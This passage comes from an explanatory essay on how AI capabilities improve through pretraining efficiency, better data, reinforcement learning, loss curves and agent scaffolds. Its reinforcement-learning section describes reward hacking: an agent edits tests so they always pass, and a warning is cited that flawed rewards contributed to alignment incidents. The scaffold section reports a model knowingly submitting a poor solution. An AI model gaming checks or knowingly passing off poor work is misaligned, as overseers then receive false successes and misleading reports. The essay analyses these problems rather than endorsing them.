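The exact total is very uncertain. The LSTM runs used less than about 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by five orders of magnitude, an extrapolation that Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calls heroic. If the true difference between the two slopes is 25% larger or smaller than measured, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. Few people have tuned LSTMs for large runs, and better settings might narrow the gap. The finding that two changes account for most of the total is more certain, because it held in all of the team's sensitivity checks.

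### Choosing the scale of the comparison

If a method's benefit depends on scale, so does any measurement of it. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains larger and larger mixture-of-experts transformers without changing the design. The developer's algorithms appear to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers, over which they have a constant twofold advantage.

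Davidson shows how the same issue affects a company that measures its own progress. In his invented example, the company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and newer methods in 2026. It can estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would have needed to match the 2026 model. If they would have needed 10^26 FLOP, the efficiency gain is 3.3-fold.

Alternatively, the company can train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, the gain is 2.5-fold. Unlike the first figure, this one excludes the extra benefit that the new methods bring in a larger training run. Davidson wants the second figure because he is asking how fast AI could improve if AI systems took over the research while the supply of chips stayed fixed.

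The two figures are close because the training run only tripled in size between the comparisons. Davidson guesses that AI companies use the first method but repeat it every few months, so their internal estimates are only slightly too high for his purpose. The distortion can be much larger in a historical study that compares today's models with LSTMs, because training runs grew by many orders of magnitude in between. He asks companies to publish both figures, which would show how much the choice of method matters.

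### Better data or better models

Scale-dependent methods cannot explain much progress when training runs hardly grow. Ho thinks training runs hardly grew over the past year or so, and that better data probably explains the improvement in that period. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but Patel and Han (2026) did in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

Patel and Han collected public datasets and published model recipes (architecture, optimizer and training settings) from 2019 to 2025. They then trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss on a fixed text would have favored whichever dataset most resembled that text.

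At 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two factors multiply, the total reduction is about 44-fold over six years, or a little less than twofold a year. Data accounts for about two thirds of that on a logarithmic scale. The gains were mostly independent, so a developer could use a new dataset with an old recipe and still get most of the dataset's benefit.

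The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Newer collections such as UltraFineWeb draw on scrapes of the whole web and use much cleverer filters, such as classifiers trained to predict which text will improve a model.

Patel and Han warn that these data gains may shrink in larger models. A small model has little capacity, so poor text takes up room that good text could use, while a large model can learn from both. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large run has to repeat it many times. Two other studies support this. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), keeping only the best 3% of documents worked best at small compute budgets, but lighter filtering did better at larger ones. This shift was much more gradual when the model stayed the same size and only the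 amount of text grew. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that with enough compute, training on unfiltered text worked best.

The choice of benchmarks may also have favored the newer datasets. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach discusses a similar comparison, in which a small model trained on FineWeb-Edu matched GPT-2 with about a tenth of the tokens. But GPT-2's developers probably trained it on the same text many times, which is inefficient, and FineWeb-Edu may be closer to the test material. He suspects that improving the quality of the text without changing the amount gives a two- to fourfold gain.

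The 3.7-fold figure for models, however, leaves out what Patel and Han consider the main achievement of model research, which was to make larger runs possible. As models and clusters of chips grow, memory runs out, training becomes very slow, and the adjustments to the parameters can become far too large or shrink to almost nothing. Much of researchers' effort has gone into solving these problems. A method that prevents a run of 10^25 FLOP from failing may show no benefit at 10^19 FLOP, where the run would have succeeded anyway.

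*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a rough check based on nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a model as good as GPT-2 for about $73. Training GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000, roughly 600 times as much. The essay suggests that sixfold came from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from running the calculations more efficiently, and eightfold from better data. These factors are guesses chosen to multiply to the known total, but they also give data a larger share of the gain than model design at small scale.

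### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows how small improvements accumulate. Entrants try to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Every record comes with its code, so the next entrant can build on it. Karpathy's starting version took 45 minutes in 2024. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contributors had cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025, and later to 2 minutes 20 seconds, partly with methods not published elsewhere.

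*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the records since then. Most cut training time by 3% or less. One contributor saved 2% by changing how much text the model processed at a time over the course of training, and another saved 1% by updating a software library. These small savings and a few larger ones brought the time down to 39.9 seconds.

Gundlach analysed the contest when the total speed-up was about thirtyfold. Almost all of it came from using fewer FLOP, while running the same operations faster contributed only about 1.1-fold. The contest began only in 2024, but entrants could start by adding methods that other researchers had developed since 2019. Spread over the seven years since GPT-2, the gain is about 1.6-fold a year, close to what his team's experiments imply for runs of 10^18 FLOP.

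In October 2026, Brunborg cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. He used the computer's mostly idle CPUs to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. Over seven years, the old record implies a 1.8-fold gain a year and the new one implies 2.4-fold, so a single idea can change the estimate a lot.

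The new record also shows a weakness in using loss as the target. On some rare passages in the test text, including lines from *Moby-Dick*, the model with hints had a loss below 0.2, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without them. Because the target is an average, near-perfect predictions of repeated text can offset worse predictions elsewhere.

The contest cannot show how much methods help in large runs. Its entrants work with small models and fixed data, and its founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale. Gundlach found similar but slightly smaller gains in a second track for medium-sized models. He found no clear case of a method whose benefit depends strongly on scale, but this is unsurprising because the contest rewards speed at one size.

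### Methods the experiments left out

Critics object that Gundlach and colleagues tested only a handful of methods and stopped in 2023. Developers of open-weight models have since published many more. Three of the most prominent are mixture-of-experts designs with many small ("fine-grained") experts, compressed attention, and the Muon optimizer. Including these methods would have raised the total, but the objection does less to weaken the conclusion about scale.

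Muon has the simplest effect, which is to reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss. *Muon* (2025) reports that the optimizer needed 48% to 52% of the FLOP that AdamW did, and that this saving grew only slightly with model size. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) also found an advantage in models of 100 million to 4 billion parameters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) extended the comparison to a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, where Muon could process twice as much text per parameter update and still reach a lower loss. Muon is thus useful to both large and small developers, and the gain is about as big as the earlier one from replacing stochastic gradient descent with AdamW.

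Mixture-of-experts designs appear to help much more than the twofold gain that Gundlach and colleagues took from older papers. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found across more than 300 trained models that the advantage over ordinary transformers grew steadily with compute. A model designed with the resulting formula was over seven times as efficient as its ordinary equivalent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* puts that result at about 10^22 FLOP and cites another study with a 20-fold gain at only 10^20. The size of the effect is still in doubt, but both studies found that it increases with scale. Using sevenfold instead of twofold would raise the 2023 total from about 3,400-fold to about 12,000-fold, and the share from scale-dependent changes from 88% to about 97%.

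The gains from compressed attention are harder to measure because it mainly saves memory. A transformer stores data about every earlier token in its context, and these methods shrink what it has to store. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* says that an early version, multi-query attention, helps small models little and big models much more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* calls such methods very important for handling long texts but finds no good way to quantify their benefit. This is a serious gap for understanding agents, because their prompts grow with every tool call. An experiment that used short passages and measured savings in FLOP would miss most of the benefit.

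The number of omitted methods is a weaker argument. Developers have published dozens, but together they may add much less than their individual gains suggest, as the four old components did in the transformer experiment. Someone would have to remove the newer methods together, in large runs, to find out what they add.

### What smaller developers gain

A published method can save some developers much more compute than others. By the formulas above, switching to the 2022 rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 for a developer whose largest run is 10^20 FLOP, and by a factor of 46 for one whose largest run is 10^25 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained far more from algorithmic progress than small ones, whose gains may have been closer to those from better hardware.

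Developers without the largest budgets can still benefit. At 10^24 FLOP, a little less than Arcee used for the model described earlier, the same switch cuts the compute needed by a factor of 18. Those at a disadvantage are mainly university groups and small companies whose training runs are thousands of times smaller than those at the frontier. They may also overlook a valuable method because it looks no better than the old one in their own tests.

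Some improvements, such as strict data filtering, favor small runs instead. A small developer can also download text that others have already filtered. In Patel and Han's experiments at 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the newest public ones saved more than three times as much compute as adopting six years of published improvements in model design.

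## What reinforcement learning adds

The savings described so far come mostly from pretraining. But a model learns most of an agent's working habits during reinforcement learning. For example, it learns to run the tests before reporting that a bug is fixed. According to Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it draw on that knowledge, and the scaffold lets it apply the knowledge to a job.

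### From a task to an update

Say a developer wants its model to get better at fixing bugs. An engineer, or another model, prepares a copy of a software project with a known bug, a short description of what goes wrong, and some tests that fail until the bug is gone. The project, the tools for working on it and the program that scores the result make up an environment.

The training software starts several copies of the environment, perhaps eight, and runs the agent in each one. The eight attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. When an attempt ends, the grader runs the tests and gives a score of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. One common method then compares each attempt with its group:

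advantage = score − average score of the group

If two of the eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, so the passing attempts get an advantage of +0.75 and the failing ones get −0.25. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. The grader doesn't identify which of an attempt's hundreds of steps helped. Useful steps become more likely because, over thousands of tasks, they appear more often in successful attempts.

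If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. For a model that solves a task with probability *p*, the chance of getting a mixed group is

1 − *p*^8 − (1 − *p*)^8.

Reinforcement learning that compares a model's attempts at the same task, scored only as success or failure, learns from the task only when some attempts succeed and others fail. With eight attempts, the chance of this is 99% for a task that the model solves half the time, 8% for one that it solves once in a hundred attempts, and less than 1% for one that it solves once in a thousand. This kind of training therefore works best on tasks the model can already solve occasionally. A better pretrained model can solve more tasks at least occasionally, so it can learn more from reinforcement learning.

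### Where the compute goes

Most of the chip time in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts, even though the updates take more FLOP. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and learning from it takes about 6, as in pretraining. But a chip can process all the tokens of a finished attempt together during an update, while during an attempt it has to produce them one after another and spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. If chips reached 30% of their top speed in updates and 5% in generation (invented figures), generation would take up two thirds of the chip time. Waiting for tests to finish adds to this, as does generating groups of attempts that developers discard because every attempt got the same score. A FLOP total therefore understates how many chips the work needs.

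A rough calculation gives an idea of the amounts. NVIDIA's model, described earlier, has 55 billion active parameters. If an attempt runs to 50,000 tokens, generating it and learning from it takes

8 × (55 × 10^9) × 50,000 = 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP,

leaving out attention. With 16 attempts at each of 100,000 tasks, the total is 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or about half a percent of what NVIDIA used for pretraining. (The token and task counts are invented.) To spend as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, the developer would need 19 million such tasks, or would have to go through a smaller set many times.

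### Environments as an input

A developer with plenty of chips and the best published methods could still run out of good tasks. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, according to 机器之心. Someone has to build each one, and different kinds of work need different environments. An environment for repairing Python programs won't teach a model to prepare tax returns. Developers also need harder tasks as the model improves, because once it solves a task nearly every time, its groups of attempts no longer contain a mix of successes and failures.

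The grader is often the difficult part. If an agent learning to fix bugs can edit the tests, one attempt will eventually change a test so that it always passes, and the grader will give that attempt full marks. The next update makes the trick more likely. More compute makes the problem worse, because more attempts will find the flaw and more updates will reinforce it. Kaplan gives this as a reason to worry about very heavy reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports his warning that one oversight in an environment's rewards can teach a model to seek high scores for their own sake, and that damaged environments played a part in some recent alignment incidents.

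It makes more sense to treat environments as a third input to progress than to count them under compute or algorithms. They are made largely from expert labour and, increasingly, from the work of other models. An analyst who compares scores with training compute will credit better environments to algorithms, because better data counts as algorithmic progress. But developers can reuse a published optimizer at almost no cost, while they have to pay for new tasks and graders each time they move into a new field.

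### Same loss, different scores

The best public evidence of how much reinforcement learning adds comes from models with almost the same pretraining loss. Kaplan used the losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 and set them against scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
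| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained the reasoning models o1 and o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning. Their pretraining loss is hardly better than GPT-4o's, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5, a larger model without that training, predicts text better than all three but scores 12 points below o3.

Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. Each company measures loss on its own text, so Claude's losses can't be compared with those of OpenAI's models. Among more recent models, Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points above Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower, and Fable 5.2 gained another 4.8 points with a further drop in loss of 0.011. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a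 model's capability but no upper bound (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

Training after pretraining can therefore add a great deal, but it is harder to tell how much of the gain came from compute and how much from method. OpenAI has not published how much compute it used for reinforcement learning on o1 or o3. When it released o3 in April 2025, it said it had increased both training compute and the compute for reasoning at run time by another order of magnitude. The step from GPT-4o to o1 could therefore be mainly a new method and the step from o1 to o3 mainly more compute, but better environments could account for part of either. Both reasoning models also write far more text per answer than GPT-4o, so part of their advantage comes from using more compute at run time.

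Pretraining still seems to matter, despite GPT-4.5's position in the table. The fairer comparison is with GPT-4o, since neither is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 has a lower loss and scores 10 points higher. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4.5 would have scored with o3's training on top. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, regards the many techniques in modern AI, including reinforcement learning, as mostly ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from pretraining.

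The two views are compatible if each stage makes the other more productive. In an invented example, better pretraining alone might add 10 points, reinforcement learning alone 15, and both together 35. The extra 10 points come from combining the two, so the measured gain from reinforcement learning would be 25 points if it were added after the better pretraining, but only 15 if it were added first.

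Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), estimated the split using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and how well its underlying pretrained model predicts text. With text prediction held fixed, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. About 52% of the yearly improvement (interval 35% to 75%) therefore came without the pretrained models getting better at predicting text.

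That half includes everything outside pretraining, such as distillation from stronger models and longer reasoning at run time, so it overestimates the effect of reinforcement learning. But the study also leaves out some of that effect, because all 19 models are reasoning models and the trend doesn't include the jump that came with the first reasoning models. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading closed models.

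### How far more reinforcement learning compute goes

For pretraining, researchers have had formulas relating compute to results since 2020. Comparable work on reinforcement learning is more recent. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time on experiments and found that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

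score = *R* + (*A* − *R*) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*)

Here *R* is the score before reinforcement learning, *A* is the ceiling the score approaches, *C* is the compute spent, *M* is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. The fit was good enough to predict the result of a 100,000-chip-hour run.

To see what the formula implies, take a model that starts at 40%, with a ceiling of 70%, a midpoint of 10,000 chip-hours and *B* = 1. After 10,000 hours it scores 55%, after 100,000 hours 67%, and after a million hours just under 70%. The first tenfold increase adds 12 points and the second adds between 2 and 3. (These numbers are invented, and the ceiling applies to one model on one set of tasks. A developer can raise it with a better pretrained model or, often, with better tasks.)

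Khatri and colleagues also compared training recipes. Many of the details that researchers argue about changed only how quickly a run approached its ceiling, but some choices changed the ceiling. A better recipe can thus reach performance that the old one would not reach with any amount of compute. Two scores, such as those of o1 and o3, are therefore not enough to tell whether a developer used more compute with the same recipe or switched to a better one.

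Growth in reinforcement learning has had a clear effect on agents, though a smaller one than some people expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) revisited his earlier argument that progress in 2025 could be very fast, perhaps reaching a time horizon of eight hours by August, when he was writing. Developers did scale up reinforcement learning a lot, but he saw no very large jumps. METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically. He estimated that progress was roughly 50% faster than the historical rate.

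Developers of open-weight models have given a few figures for reinforcement learning's share of training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported about 147,000 chip-hours for the extra training that turned its V3 model into the reasoning model R1, most of it reinforcement learning. V3 had taken about 2.8 million, so the addition was around 5%. For DeepSeek-V3.2, at the end of 2025, the company gave a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining and described more than 1,800 automatically generated environments. The 2025 reports on two other Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5, describe in detail how the developers generated tasks and ran attempts but give no total for reinforcement learning compute.

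Reinforcement learning's share of training compute determines how long it can keep growing without a large increase in the total. If it takes 1% of a developer's training compute, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. If it already takes half, a tenfold increase makes the total five and a half times as large. Some of the rapid progress since 2024 may therefore come from scaling up a stage that started very small. dprkay (2026) guesses in *dprkay's Shortform* that the share may now be too high to double again. The DeepSeek figures are lower, but they come from 2025 and from a company with far fewer chips than the leading American developers.

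### The speed-ups of 2024 and 2025

Progress sped up around the time developers adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, as we would expect if the method made a big difference. Epoch AI found that the best models gained about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. In a separate calculation starting from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, Epoch AI found a gain of 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The April date is five months before that release, so the statistics only roughly locate the change. METR's time horizon also began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024.

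Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight possible shapes for the trend, from a straight line to a curve that rises to infinity, by fitting each to earlier data and checking how well it predicted later results. On three of four measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

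The fourth measure, an index built from a coding test called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. Models get five tries to submit working code and have no outside tools, which isn't the kind of work developers have been training them for. That fits the idea that environments matter, because the three measures that did speed up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a speed-up. Epoch AI also points out that developers began using more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute per answer within a few months of one another, so the trend can't be used to separate their effects.

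In late 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that the speed-up of 2024 was OpenAI's. OpenAI began to improve about twice as fast and took the lead, so for a while its trend and the industry's were the same. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. So two companies each doubled their rate once, about a year apart, rather than the whole industry doubling its rate twice.

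nostalgebraist's explanation is that Anthropic scaled up reasoning-focused reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. The usual account of the second speed-up is that AI agents were by then helping with the research. But nobody explained the first one that way, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. If one cause can account for both, there is less need for a second.

This is a good argument, but it leaves some things unexplained. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 7.6 points above its predecessor at the same loss, so training after pretraining was already improving Anthropic's models well before the trend changed. Pretraining also improved, with loss falling from 0.279 for that model to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. dprkay suggests that Mythos brought a single jump, followed by a rate of improvement about 1.6 times the old one. Anthropic was also hiring,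 and some of the pattern could be noise because there are few models and the error bars are wide.

Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. That does not rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, because a company that starts with very little reinforcement learning can multiply the compute it uses for it several times over and hardly change its total training compute.

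### OpenAI's loss curve

Since early 2026 pretraining itself seems to have sped up, at least at OpenAI. Pachocki published losses measured on code that the company kept out of its training data. Raschka explains that such a loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens. If OpenAI calculated its figures this way, GPT-4o, with a loss of 0.904, typically gave the correct token a probability of 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra, with a loss of 0.761, typically gave it 47%.

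Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, although they are almost three years apart. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Loss then fell faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data and found that it fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the older rate.

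Reinforcement learning comes after the stage this loss measures, so it can't have caused the drop directly. (It may have helped indirectly, since models trained with it can write or select text for the next model's pretraining.) Something else must have changed, unless only the measurements changed.

The measurements may be flawed. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that the set of test code is small. Newer models also train on more code than older ones did, which would lower their loss on code in particular. Ivanov's results are somewhat reassuring, because measuring prediction on code, web pages or a mixture made little difference in the open-weight models he tested.

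OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the comparison between them. If the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,200 tokens and the new one into 1,000, two models that predict the whole file equally well, with a total loss of 960, would have losses of 0.80 and 0.96 per token. If the published figures don't correct for this, GPT-4o looks worse than it should next to GPT-4, and the curve is too flat in 2024. That would exaggerate the contrast between the two periods, but it would not create the steep fall of 2026.

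Anthropic's figures are a useful check because they come from different text. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, loss fell by about 0.018 a year. From Mythos Preview in April 2026 to an unreleased model in November, it fell by about 0.043 a year. The rate increased 2.4-fold, compared with sevenfold for OpenAI. This figure is rough because the endpoints are models of different kinds, but it suggests that the recent improvement is real and that something particular to OpenAI made its rate increase so much more.

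gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, has a simple account of what that was. OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers went on finding better methods. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Having fixed its problems, the company could apply the accumulated methods together and then train several larger models in quick succession on chips it already had. Outsiders usually put the largest training runs at three to four months, and the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 leave time for that. gw presents this as the explanation that others have to beat, without claiming to know that it is true.

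The sizes involved make it plausible. Under the 2022 scaling rule from the previous section, the part of the loss above an unavoidable floor shrinks in proportion to compute^0.154. The rule describes other text, and nobody has published the floor for OpenAI's code, so it can give only a rough idea of the gain in effective compute between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra:

- about 3-fold if there is no floor
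- about 17-fold if the floor is 0.5
- about 60-fold if the floor is 0.6

The two models came out two and a half years apart. At the sixfold yearly rate from the Rosetta Stone study, methods alone would improve almost 90-fold in that time, or 16-fold at a threefold yearly rate. So if OpenAI put most of those gains into its pretrained models only in 2026, progress at an ordinary pace could account for much of the drop, and perhaps all of it, even before counting larger runs. It is unclear how much larger the runs became. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training FLOP, which OpenAI has not published.

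The remaining candidate is AI help with research, which fits the later part of the drop better than its start. The model at the bend must have finished pretraining by about February 2026, so researchers settled on most of its methods in 2025, when their AI tools were weaker. Later models could have benefited more. According to METR's analysis, as 机器之心 describes it, capability gains have sped up much less than the fall in loss, so a sevenfold faster fall in loss does not mean that AI is making research seven times as fast.

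If gw is right, the curve should flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog of methods. If AI tools are speeding up the research itself, the steep fall should continue as the tools improve. An unreleased OpenAI model from November 2026, which METR left out of its fit, has a loss of 0.732, well below GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761. The fall had not stopped by then, but a few more months of progress are consistent with either account.

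## What scaffolds and spending at run time add

Pretraining and reinforcement learning change the model. Developers can also improve an agent without changing the model, by building a better scaffold or letting the agent use more tokens per task. These two methods are easy to confuse, because many scaffolds raise an agent's score partly by making it use more tokens.

### What the parts of a scaffold do

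In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from mini-SWE-agent, the 100-line scaffold described earlier, and added one part at a time to see what each contributed. They used ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from scratch and can run the original to see how it behaves. Two Chinese models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempted all 200 tasks, with a limit of 300 steps for each.

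An agent with only a command line must edit files with shell commands. A small mistake can damage a file, and printing a long file can fill the agent's history. Adding separate tools for reading part of a file, changing a passage and finding files by name raised Qwen's score by 4.6 points and DeepSeek's by 3.5.

Context management keeps an agent's history from growing too long for the model. Hu and colleagues tested a version that saved long outputs to disk, left a short preview in the prompt, and summarised older steps when space ran out. It cut the text sent to the model by 54% for Qwen and 77% for DeepSeek, but scores fell by 4.9 and 3.9 points. The researchers think the agents lost requirements and debugging details they still needed. The agents also took 41% and 62% fewer steps, so stopping too soon may explain some of the drop in scores.

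Planning tools keep an agent from losing track of a long job. Both models improved slightly when the scaffold kept showing them a to-do list. Plans can also do harm. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 once made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

Checking addresses both stopping too early and exploring for too long. On one ProgramBench task, the agent in the plain scaffold ran the original program only 3 times before writing its own version, which passed 62% of the tests. With all the new parts, it ran the original 45 times and its version passed 75%. On another task, the agent wasted 133 runs in the plain scaffold and passed 25%, but with the new parts it used 43 runs and passed 68%. Of the new parts, sub-agents brought the largest gain, 5.9 points for Qwen and 4.5 for DeepSeek.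 These are separate copies of the model with narrow assignments, such as comparing the two programs' outputs. Sub-agents with general roles, such as "architecture design", lowered the scores.

Retries address bad luck. If an agent's chance of success is *p*, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* independent tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*,

which is 97% for five tries at 50% each. The real gain is usually smaller, because failures cluster on particular tasks. On the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours mentioned earlier, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If it succeeds half the time on the rest, five tries raise the share of tasks it solves at least once from 50% to 66%. The scaffold also has to recognise the successful try, for example by running tests. Some scaffolds apply the same idea to single steps. In METR's Triframe, several copies of the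 model propose an action, other copies rate the proposals, and the scaffold carries out only the best one.

Adding all the parts at once raised ProgramBench scores by 7.4 points for Qwen and 6.2 for DeepSeek. This is less than the sum of the separate gains from the file tools and the specialised sub-agents, partly because the combination includes the parts that lowered scores on their own.

### Changing the scaffold and changing the model

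Hu and colleagues also ran two full-featured scaffolds, OpenCode and Claude Code, under the same step limit. NanoHarness is their name for mini-SWE-agent with all the added parts.

| Scaffold | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gain from changing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.88 | 45.14 | +2.26 |
| NanoHarness | 50.25 | 51.35 | +1.10 |
| OpenCode | 51.68 | 52.48 | +0.80 |
| Claude Code | 52.33 | 52.76 | +0.43 |
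| Gain from the simplest scaffold to the best | +9.45 | +7.62 | |

The scaffold matters far more than the model here, but switching models could not gain much because the two are about equally strong. The budgets are also equal only in steps, not in tokens, and in the simplest scaffold DeepSeek read two and a half times as much text per task as Qwen. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, reports a similar result. Moving the model HY4 to a better scaffold added 11.0 points, while replacing a weaker model with HY4 in the same scaffold added 5.1 or 6.0, depending on the pair.

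In comparisons with a wider range of models, however, results vary more with the model than with the scaffold. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) tested eight models and four scaffolds across many benchmarks and found that the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between scaffolds. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 143 entries on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out in a computer terminal. He treated each entry's ability as the sum of a model effect, a scaffold effect and an effect specific to that combination of model and scaffold. The model accounted for 88% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 8% and the combination for 4%.

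By these estimates, if a typical agent solves a task half the time, using a scaffold one standard deviation better than average raises the chance of success to about 62%. Using a model one standard deviation better than average instead raises it to about 82%.

Bulut's results for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real Python projects, show how easily such an analysis can mislead. Across all 166 entries, scaffolds appear to account for 38% of the variance. But 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, so the data cannot separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. Among the 35 entries whose models and scaffolds each appear in several combinations, the scaffold's share drops to 14%, with an interval from 2% to 39%. A scaffold's effect also depends on the model it is paired with. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in one company's agent, but GPT-4o scored only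 26% in the same agent, compared with 38% or 39% in two other scaffolds.

Results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs the same models in different scaffolds and records the cost, seem to contradict this. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that, on HAL, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks in a scaffold made for software repair and 34% in HAL's general-purpose scaffold. For GPT-5, the figures were 46% and 12%. In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in HAL scores than models did, after controlling for the benchmark and the price of each run.

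Controlling for price removes much of the difference between models, because better models tend to cost more. HAL also mostly compares specialised scaffolds with one general scaffold that suits some tasks badly. The large gaps between scaffolds show that a poor one can greatly lower a good model's score, but good scaffolds may still differ little from each other.

METR's comparison supports this reading. METR usually measures time horizons with simple scaffolds of its own, and critics suspected that the commercial ones would do much better. So a METR researcher ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, with the same token budget that each model had in METR's scaffold. Neither commercial scaffold was clearly better. When the researcher resampled the results many times to gauge the uncertainty, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of samples and Codex in 14.5%. (People mostly use these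 products interactively, and GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help to a user who did not exist.)

None of these studies measures how much scaffolds have improved over time, and Gundlach, Brown and colleagues say that HAL has too little data to measure it. But a loop of about 100 lines of code still scores within ten points of Claude Code on ProgramBench, so most of the progress in agents since 2023 has probably come from better models.

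### Scaffolds that AI systems improve

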